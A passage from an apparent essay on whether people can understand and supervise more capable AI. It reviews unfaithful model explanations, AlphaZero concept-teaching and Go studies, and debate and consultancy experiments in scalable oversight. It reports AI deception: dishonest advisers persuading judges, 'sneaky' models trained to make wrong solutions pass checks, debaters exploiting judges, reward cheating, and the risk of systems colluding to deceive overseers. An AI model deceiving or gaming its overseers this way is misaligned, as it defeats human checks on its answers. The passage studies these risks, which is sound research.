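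Another Anthropic team looked inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model said it had carried the one, the method children learn at school. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes between behaviourally faithful and explanatorily faithful explanations. The model's explanation is behaviourally faithful, since carrying the one does give 95, but it isn't explanatorily faithful, because its steps don't match the steps inside the model.

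The legibility of a model's reasoning can fail separately. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding it almost entirely for correct answers, and the model's reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. Rewarding a later model for keeping to one language helped but slightly lowered its performance. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor.

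None of this shows that the hidden reasoning is too hard for people to understand. Noticing that "the examples were all A" and adding the last digits separately are both very simple. Unfaithful text matters more for step 5, because a person who checks the written reasoning may not be checking the reasoning the model used, and people may also defer to reasoning simply because it is shown.

A person can test a stated reason by changing the facts. Pafla and colleagues imagine a clinic that uses a scoring rule to decide which patients with chest pain to send straight to a heart specialist. Patients get 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and half a point for being over 65, and lose 1 if there is a clear cause elsewhere in the body. Anyone with 2 points or more is sent to the specialist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal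 trace has 1.5 points. If her troponin then comes back raised, she has 2.5, and everybody can see that the troponin result changed the decision. The imagined clinic later adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin were different, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The doctor could still run the chatbot twice, changing only that fact, and compare the recommendations. This would test the stated reason for that patient, but unlike the scoring rule, it wouldn't guarantee that the same change would have the same effect for the next one.

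### Whether capable AI will share human concepts

Researchers disagree about whether the differences between human and AI concepts will shrink or grow as AI systems become more capable. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that the differences will shrink. It holds that as models get larger and better, their representations become more alike, even when some learn from images and others from text, because they are all learning about the same world.

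There is some evidence that human and AI representations share structure. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that very different vision networks share a set of dimensions, and that these dimensions also best match activity in human brains. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models, measured how often each dimension turned up in other models, and asked people to label a sample of them. People could see no clear meaning in 4% of the most widely shared dimensions, compared with 78% of the least shared.

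The same study also found evidence against the hypothesis. Larger or more accurate models did not share more dimensions with the other models. Dimensions unique to one model also mattered about as much to how that model grouped images as the shared dimensions did.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, from AI safety research, is the related idea that the world itself favours certain concepts, so different minds studying it will arrive at roughly the same ones. Temperature is an example, since it is useful to any mind trying to predict how a gas behaves. John Wentworth thinks the hypothesis is probably right, and argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that it is his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. Yudkowsky had written that the contents of an AI system are "utterly alien on a staggering scale", and that they would not translate well into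 human thought even if people could see past the numbers inside the system. Wentworth gives this view a 10–20% chance of being basically correct. He thinks that if it is, people could not reliably get such a system to follow instructions, because what they meant would not translate faithfully into its concepts.

A comment below the post, which another commenter treats as Yudkowsky's, is much milder. The writer expects AI systems to have recognisable thoughts about electrons, but to differ more from humans on concepts that depend on the thinker, such as "easy to understand". An AI system might not have that category, and might instead classify problems by which of seven kinds of method works on them.

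This dispute is mostly about whether human concepts can be translated into the AI system's terms. Step 4 instead requires that some of the AI system's concepts cannot be translated into human terms. If an AI system had every human concept and many others, Wentworth would be right and step 4 could still be true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn, at least where those networks generalise, meaning that they do well on cases they were not trained on. A network generalises by picking up regularities in its training data, and regularities make a short explanation possible. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that people can't understand every short description. They also argue that interpretability can't succeed unless the principle is true, which gives interpretability researchers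 a reason to hope that it is true but isn't evidence for it.

If the principle covers every algorithm that any network will ever learn, then step 4 is false. If it says only that people could understand most of what matters in most networks, then the principle and step 4 could both be true. This weaker version is the only one that experiments are likely to support.

### Different from human concepts, or impossible to learn

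Concepts that differ from human ones may still be easy to learn. "Animals, but also cages and wire mesh" is an odd category, but a reader can learn it from that short description. The same is true of sorting problems by which of seven methods solves them, which the comment about alien concepts describes in a few words.

The dimensions in which people saw no clear meaning are a harder case, but the people in that study were only labelling what they saw, and nobody had tried to teach them the dimensions. Training might help, as it does for radiologists, who learn to see tumours that most people can't see when they first look at an X-ray.

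In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people images that had fooled neural networks and asked them to guess the network's answer from a choice of labels. People did better than chance, even with images that looked like television static. They had picked up some trace of the network's concept without any training, though they had not learned the concept itself. The static-like images seem the best candidates for something people could never learn to see, since whatever makes one of them a "cat" to the network may be spread thinly over thousands of pixels. To find out whether people can learn such a concept properly, an experimenter would have to teach it with examples and then test people on new ones, as researchers have done with chess concepts from the program AlphaZero.

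## Experiments that teach people what an AI has learned

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and soon played far better than any human. Grandmasters have studied its games ever since, but they mostly look for ideas they already have words for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal vectors for ideas missing from human chess, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

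### How the researchers found the concepts

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search program then uses the network to explore sequences of moves and replies, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the most promising sequence.

Schut and colleagues compared a sequence that AlphaZero chose with one that it had explored and rejected. Every position along a sequence produces a vector inside the network. The researchers looked for a list of weights that gives the chosen sequence a higher score than the rejected one at every step, where the score is each number in the vector times its weight, added up. Suppose the vectors had only three numbers:

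| | Chosen sequence | Rejected sequence |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) |
| After two moves | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |

The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 2 against 1, then 3 against 1. The weights (1, 1, 0) also work, but the method keeps the total size of the weights small, which tends to leave most of them at zero. The resulting list of weights is a candidate concept, a direction in the network's space that goes with a certain kind of plan. The vectors in the layers the researchers searched have 16,384 numbers each, so one comparison leaves far too many possibilities. The researchers narrowed these down by adding rejected sequences that branched off later in the plan. The search would miss any concept that the network stores in a form other than a direction.

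Many of the candidate concepts were probably already familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had not been trained on human games. Others applied to only one position. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other.

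They then checked whether another network could learn each concept. The "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that agreed with the finished program on fewer than one in five of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It learned considerably more this way than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of concept positions did as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, but Schut and colleagues attribute this to how they selected the student, so the figure is not the share of concepts they tried and failed to teach.

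The last filter was for novelty. The researchers collected the vectors that the network produces for positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games. In one late layer, the vectors from human games varied in 7,857 independent directions and those from AlphaZero's games in 8,269. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept using a limited number of directions from one set or the other. Suppose the concept is the vector (3, 4), the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The closest the human direction can get is (3, 0), with a squared error of 4² = 16, while AlphaZero's can get to (0, 4), with a squared error of 3² = 9. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the human ones, however many were used.

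This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates after both filters. A concept that passes is easier to describe in terms of AlphaZero's games than in terms of grandmasters' games. A player may still have had the idea, even if it rarely shows up in the sample.

### Teaching four grandmasters

All four players were former or current world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, attempting four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four new ones after it. In the lesson, the players reviewed the first puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves and expected continuations. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

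| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

One of the puzzles shows the difficulty the players faced. The grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead, Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

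The pawn's advance determines whether a later queen sacrifice works. After some exchanges in the middle of the board, Black moves a knight so that a bishop attacks White's queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. But the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king, so White has the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its starting square.

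In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues concede that the link between the two puzzles may not be obvious. They say both use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach a long-term goal, often by improving where the pieces stand. The player who studied this concept, whose score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, called one of the ideas useful but "not natural".

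A reader who has followed the pawn's role understands something about the sacrifice, because they can say what would have happened if the pawn had stayed put. The grandmasters' scores do not measure this understanding, since a player can find AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason. A better test would change one detail of a position and have the grandmasters judge whether the plan still works.

### How much the scores prove

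The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. If improvements and declines were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (the typical error from chance) of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the counts they report imply a standard error of at least about 0.32 when calculated across the 13 concepts, so the gain is under three standard errors instead of seven. This is still reasonable evidence of improvement, although results from the same player are not really independent.

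The players may have improved for other reasons. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The lesson may also have only primed the players to look for unusual moves. Someone who has just seen a program give away its queen will probably look harder at queen sacrifices in the next puzzle, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues think players at this level were less open to such priming because they always look for unobvious moves. However, Player 1's rise from zero to five is what one would expect if a player had started by answering in the ordinary human way and then stopped doing so.

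A control group could separate these explanations. It would need players of similar strength who spend the same time studying AlphaZero's answers to positions unrelated to the concepts, then take the same final test. If they improved as much, the original players would have learned a general taste for strange moves. The researchers used nearly this control for the student network, which they also trained on random positions. A better experiment would teach half the players concept A and the other half concept B, and test everyone on both. Few world champions are available for such experiments. A few dozen ordinary grandmasters might be enough, though some concepts may be too hard for them.

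The experiment may also have underestimated what people can learn. The players had a fixed amount of time and could not try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it didn't choose those moves. Schut and colleagues also suspect that overthinking lowered some scores.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for much longer, without anyone setting them puzzles. The longest record is a 2023 analysis by Minkyu Shin and colleagues of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the two chances are 49% and 52%, the player's move was worse by 3 percentage points. By this measure, professionals began to choose significantly better moves after superhuman programs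 appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

*Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's influence on elite players, describes a separate study by Choi and colleagues that dates the change more closely. Move quality was fairly stable until a free program of the new kind came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off two points above its earlier level in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment in South Korea, where professionals doing military service had no access to the program. They did not improve significantly, while their colleagues outside the army did. This makes the program a much more likely cause than better coaching or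 a talented generation.

Players needed the program both to copy its moves and to learn from them, so access alone doesn't show whether they understood the new moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo-like program much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy its solutions and keep using them. Copying also raises a player's score for move quality, because the program judges every move against its own. Choi and colleagues found the biggest effect early in the game, where copying is easiest because opening positions recur and players can memorise replies. The new moves that Shin and colleagues counted are some evidence of understanding, but a player may have seen a move on a computer at home before anyone played it in a tournament. A harder test would look at late-game positions that no player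 could have prepared for.

The hybrid-learning paper then reports an experiment in which people solved a planning problem in chains, each able to see the previous person's solution. A program placed in a chain improved the performance of the people immediately after it, but the gain soon disappeared later in the chain. People tended to return to the solutions they found natural. The Go players have kept their gains, perhaps because they can consult the Go program again whenever they like.

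Nobody has learned to play Go as well as the AI programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, which draws on 31,559 human games from 2016 to 2024, describes these programs as ubiquitous in serious study. But it gives AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, an Elo rating of 5,185, and no human has passed 3,900. With that difference in rating, a human could expect to win about one game in 1,600. Part of the gap comes from calculation. A program can examine thousands of positions before each move, so a player could grasp every concept it uses and still lose. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the programs have concepts people can't learn.

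### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without a name for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for machine concepts. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because words such as "fork" and "pin" replace long explanations. A new word would also remind researchers that a part of a network they might otherwise call "sentiment" may not match the human concept, just as one network's "animal" dimension included cages and wire mesh.

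Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma model. They added a word to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only that word's vector. They trained the vector on requests containing the word, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one, until the model favoured the preferred kind of answer.

Two of the words carried human ideas into the model. One stood for keeping to a requested length. Without it, Gemma never met the length requirements in the test, which ranged from 400 to 1,000 words, and with it many more answers did. The other word stood for variety. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7. A model that says only those two can find a randomly chosen number at most 2 times in 9, or 22%, however often it guesses. Random guessing would succeed

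1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69%

of the time within ten guesses. With the new word in the request, Gemma's guesses became much more varied and its chances rose sharply.

Only the third word conveyed something from the machine to people. Gemma graded several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained a word for whatever distinguished its highest-graded answers from its lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused, as if the recipe were dangerous. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest grades, so the word had captured something real about its grading. The average grades were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

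The experiments showed that a model can learn a new word, which is the easier half of the proposal. Nobody tested whether people could learn the third word and predict which answers Gemma would grade highly. Hewitt and colleagues grant that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They think new words work when the concept lies just beyond what people already understand. They take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that learners progress fastest on what they can almost do alone. Schut and colleagues chose champions for the same reason.

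Some concepts that machines learn outside games can be explained without new vocabulary. Neural networks can tell a man's eye from a woman's in a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors did not know how to do. In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues studied images showing what influenced such a network and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. Five held up in tests on two further sets of photographs. One was that men's retinas tend to have longer and more branched blood vessels. The researchers then taught the five features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance before the training and did significantly better afterwards. Once described, the features were no harder to learn than other signs in the eye. The network may also use features that the researchers did not identify.

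### What a successful lesson says about step 4

Step 4 concerns only some AI reasoning. These experiments are good evidence against the stronger claim that people cannot learn anything that only AI systems have learned so far. The ophthalmologists and the Go professionals improved with material from a machine, and the grandmasters probably did too.

The chess concepts were a favourable sample, though. The grandmasters saw only concepts that were simple directions in the network, showed up in example positions and passed the teaching test. Their success with these doesn't show how many of the rejected concepts people could learn. The ideas that Schut and colleagues describe also recombine things chess players already know, such as sacrifices and weak pawns, in unusual circumstances. A concept with no familiar parts would be much harder to learn.

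The student used to test whether each concept could be taught was an earlier version of AlphaZero. It had the same design as its teacher and learned by having a program adjust its weights, so it could have learned concepts that no human could. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve might be among these, and Schut and colleagues say in the preprint that some concepts may be intrinsically hard for people. But the grandmasters had only four examples of each concept and limited time to study them, so they might have improved with more.

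## Experiments in which people judge answers they could not produce

The grandmasters had a lesson before their second test, but someone who asks a chatbot a medical or legal question usually gets just an answer, perhaps with some reasons, and has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers have turned this situation into an experiment, and they call the general problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors scalable oversight.

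In these experiments, a judge who can't reliably answer a question alone gets arguments from an AI system, or from an expert playing the part of one. The experimenters know the right answer but keep it from the judge. They count how often judges end up with the right answer and compare this score with those of judges who get no help and, where possible, people who have the knowledge the judges lack.

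The help usually takes one of two forms. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer chosen by the experimenters, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to make AI safer, two advisers argue for opposite answers. Debate depends on the assumption that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

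### Questions about stories the judge has not read

Science fiction stories are good material for such experiments because nobody can answer questions about an unfamiliar story from general knowledge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 19 people, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debating team, acted as advisers and judges. Only the advisers had read the story. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, but each round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Judges chose between two answers and were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

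With GPT-4 as the adviser, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at deceiving a judge or exposing an opponent.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a better result with AI advisers and the same kind of question. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. Their 21 human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. In earlier research, people who could read the text had scored 89% on questions of this difficulty. By that standard, debate made up 28 of the 29 percentage points the judges lost by not reading it. This probably overstates the benefit of debate, because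 Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. If readers would have scored 100% on those, debate made up 70% of the loss.

The amount of argument may matter too. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and others found no benefit from debates of one or two turns on questions from the same collection.

### Claims about COVID-19 and unfamiliar technologies

People already have opinions about many of the questions they put to AI systems, unlike questions about a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore used claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds with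 either two GPT-4o advisers (a debate) or one (a consultancy). Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

The consultancy average hides two large effects in opposite directions. The paper's breakdown of the sessions gives these figures:

| | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
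| Consultant argued for the wrong answer (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

A consultant who was right changed the minds of 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while a consultant who was wrong changed the minds of 51% of those who had started out right. So the judges had some ability to tell good reasons from bad ones, but wrong consultants still often persuaded them.

The overall score for consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong, which the experimenters chose. If judges kept responding at the rates in the table, they would do as well with a consultant as with debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a consultant who was right 95% of the time, they would score 82%. They would score 95% if they always agreed with that consultant, so using their own judgement would lower their score. The experiment is good evidence that an opponent protects people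 from a dishonest adviser, but poor evidence that debate is the best way to use an adviser who is honest and usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, mentions that other researchers have criticised this kind of consultancy as a benchmark, and instead studies an "open" kind, where the adviser picks its own side.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer and more capable adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. They tested 507 people, in five groups, on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Each judge saw one session, and each side of a debate had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group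 and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

Guessing could explain part of this gain. The starting score of 41.3% is below the 50% expected by chance, so people who guessed again after reading the debate would have moved up towards 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. With so few people, the final score is not reliably better than chance or than the consultancy group's score. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues include the people who read a debate before discussing it with others. In this larger set, 61.3% were right after reading the debate, and among roughly the most confident quarter, 75% were right. The discussions afterwards did not help. A vote that gave more weight to confident judges reached 65.3% accuracy.

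The true and false statements are another weakness, because Carro and colleagues wrote them without having experts check them.

| Study | What the advisers had that the judge lacked | Before or without help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | The story | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The story | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
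| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Scientific sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | What the model had learned in training | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 49% | 58% |

Final accuracy was highest where judges could see quotations that software had certified, and lowest where they had only the advisers' word. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the quotations made the difference, but this explanation is plausible. A judge can rely on a certified quotation no matter who presents it, although an adviser can still quote out of context.

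### How a long argument can turn on one step

The theory behind debate comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and can catch its false claims, even though the verifier could not have done the prover's work.

Suppose a ledger lists 1,024 payments, and an AI system claims that they total £50,000. The judge has time for about a dozen additions. A second AI system says the total is wrong and asks for the totals of the top and bottom halves of the list. The first system gives £26,000 and £24,000, and the judge confirms that these add up to £50,000. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half's total must be wrong too. The second system, which has added up everything, says the top half's total is wrong. The first system then has to split that half in two, and so on. After ten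 splits they reach a single payment, which the first system gave as £75. The judge looks it up in the ledger, where it is listed as £57.

The judge has done ten additions and looked up one entry, instead of the 1,023 additions needed to check the whole list. If the total had been right, the first system could have given true subtotals at every step, and every challenge would have ended at an entry that matched the ledger. So whichever system is telling the truth can always win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei pointed out that this works for much harder problems than sums. In theory, with two perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer needed an extremely long time.

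The second system is useful because it can show the person where to look. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a person who can question only one AI system. Their example is an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule contains any conflicts. If the organiser asks about a speaker called Lee, who has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, a single comparison is enough to reject the schedule. But without a second system to mention Lee, the organiser has to pick requirements to check at random. If one requirement in 1,024 fails, a hundred random checks will miss it 91% of the time.

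Zhang and colleagues also allow for human mistakes, which the classical theory ignores. Suppose a check, done correctly, lets a false claim through with probability *q*, and the person does it correctly with probability *c*. In the worst case, every botched check lets the claim through, so the chance that a false claim passes is

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

If a check catches half of all false claims and a person does it correctly 90% of the time, a false claim passes with probability 0.55. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person has to require six passes in a row, since 0.55⁵ is just over 0.05 and 0.55⁶ is 0.028. But a true claim also has to pass all six checks, and the person has only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of doing all six correctly. A person who does each check correctly 99% of the time needs five passes and has a 95% chance of doing all five correctly.

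Splitting up an argument therefore helps only if people are very reliable at judging the small steps. Zhang and colleagues tested no human participants, but they describe a 2020 experiment in which Saunders and others had each judge look at just one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable. Steps in ordinary arguments are rarely clear-cut, and a judge who sees only one may lack the context to assess it.

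Debate can also fail if the honest system knows that a claim is false but cannot find the false part. A dishonest system can try to cause this by breaking its argument into many subtle pieces. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate designed to prevent this. Debate also depends on the systems competing with each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. In the ledger example, the judge would have no defence if both systems agreed on £50,000.

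### Training models to write solutions that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems, training a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones and a larger model to write solutions for it. They rewarded the larger model for solutions that the small model accepted, which had to be right when the larger model was playing a "helpful" role and wrong when it was playing a "sneaky" one. As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had judged solutions during training. They got worse at judging the sneaky ones.

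When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, it became more accurate than the model they trained to be checkable, but its solutions were harder for people to check. DeepSeek also lost some accuracy, though less, when it rewarded a model for reasoning in one language. If this trade-off persists in more capable models, a company that wants the best benchmark scores will have a reason to sacrifice legibility.

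One way to avoid the trade-off would be to let one model find the answer by any method and have another write it up for human readers. That would be enough for a mathematical solution, since a reader can check each line. But the reasons given for approving a loan could be sensible and still not be the ones the first model used.

Later work has mostly used AI judges or computer programs to check answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the *Self-Proving Models* of Amit and others (2025), which learn to prove to a fixed verification program that each answer is correct. Carro and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026 that used debate in training. In the study by Wells and others, debate training improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and others found that models trained with debate were less likely to earn rewards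 by cheating than models given standard training on AI feedback.

Relying on AI judges is a problem if the aim is to produce reasoning that people can follow. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading debates seems to have helped people, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) looked for cases where debate gives an AI judge a better basis for rewarding answers. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that has learned to satisfy an AI judge may therefore not have learned to be clear to people.

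Training on human approval has a related danger, since it can make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones.

### Explanations, displayed reasoning and persuasion

Most people who use a chatbot hear only one side, as in consultancy, and explanations can then do harm. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and others in which explanations from language models helped people check facts faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. In a 2021 experiment by Maia Jacobs and others, clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a program, and some explanations seem to have made them more likely to follow its wrong recommendations. The form of an explanation can also matter. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which explanations led lay users either to rely too much on the AI or to feel overloaded.

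Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, worry about chain of thought in particular, because a model's displayed reasoning contains phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" that make it sound like a person thinking. In their account, this makes the model seem capable of taking over a person's judgement, but whether people let it do so depends on whether they also think it knows better than they do. They point out that people can plainly think, yet most of us would not ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. When an explanation shown to clinicians contradicted known medical facts, some concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

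Lack and colleagues conclude that asking models to give users reasons for their outputs "should be actively discouraged". They report no experiment of their own, and they say that chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. Their conclusion goes further than their evidence, most of which concerns other kinds of explanation. They also overlook what people would lose. Judges in the debate experiments had little to go on except the reasons AI systems gave them, and they generally did better with those reasons than without. The harm in the other studies came from reasons that nobody challenged.

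*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI out-persuaded debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This makes it risky to treat one's own conviction as evidence that an AI system is right, even though persuading people is not the same as misleading them.

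Khan and colleagues tested how advisers' persuasiveness affects the accuracy of AI judges. As the advisers became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where they heard only one adviser. Added skill helped advisers with the right answer more in debates, but helped those with the wrong answer more in consultancies. If the same is true of human judges and current models, persuasive AI is much more dangerous to someone who consults one system than to someone who hears two argue. Whether it is true remains very uncertain, because the study used models from 2024 and every question was about a story that the advisers could quote.

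### Whether the judges' errors come from limited capacity

Step 1 of the argument about AI concerns the limits of the human mind. A wrong verdict in these experiments could support that step only if the judge had reached such a limit, and most of the errors have other explanations.

Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the wrong verdicts in debates between people, the judge had decided hastily, stopping after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before the advisers could respond. The penalty for another round was small. A judge scored log₂ *p*, where *p* was the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so a judge who was 80% sure needed to become only two or three percentage points surer to justify another round. In everyday use, people often don't check at all. Lack and colleagues cite a study of the AI summaries that Google shows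 above its search results, in which fewer than 1% of searchers clicked through to the source.

Other errors came from the advisers. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in those debates, the honest adviser had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies between people, the adviser, whose score depended on winning, had obscured the relevant evidence.

In 2026 Xuhai Xu and others compared how well lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with the help of AI explanations. The lay people deferred more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Physicians presumably do not have much larger working memories than lay people, so the difference probably comes from training.

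The story experiments are the furthest from testing capacity. An average story has about 28,000 characters, which most adults could read in under half an hour, and a judge who did so would have needed no adviser. The judges lacked information, and debate could make up for this because the advisers had that information and could pass on the important parts.

To score a verdict, experimenters have to know the right answer, and in these studies they know it because someone read the story or did the science. The studies therefore test judges who know less than certain other people, and their design makes it hard to test judges on questions nobody has answered. The exceptions are questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as the factors of a large number. Experimenters could ask people to judge an AI system's answer to one of these before anyone had confirmed it, but people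 who can confirm an answer directly do not need a debate about it.

An experiment on capacity would first have to remove the other sources of error, which it could do by giving judges all the relevant information, thorough training, plenty of time and payment for accuracy. It would then vary how many variables interact in the disputed step, as the cake experiment did. If accuracy fell as that number rose, and neither notes nor further splitting restored it, limited capacity would be the best explanation.

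Debate might not help much in that case. An opponent can direct the judge to the disputed entry in the ledger, but the judge still has to be able to read it. If the disputed step is too complex for a person to understand and cannot be split into simpler ones, the opponent can call it wrong and the first system can call it right, and the judge again has to choose which to believe.

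## Proofs, code and scientific results that people accept without following them

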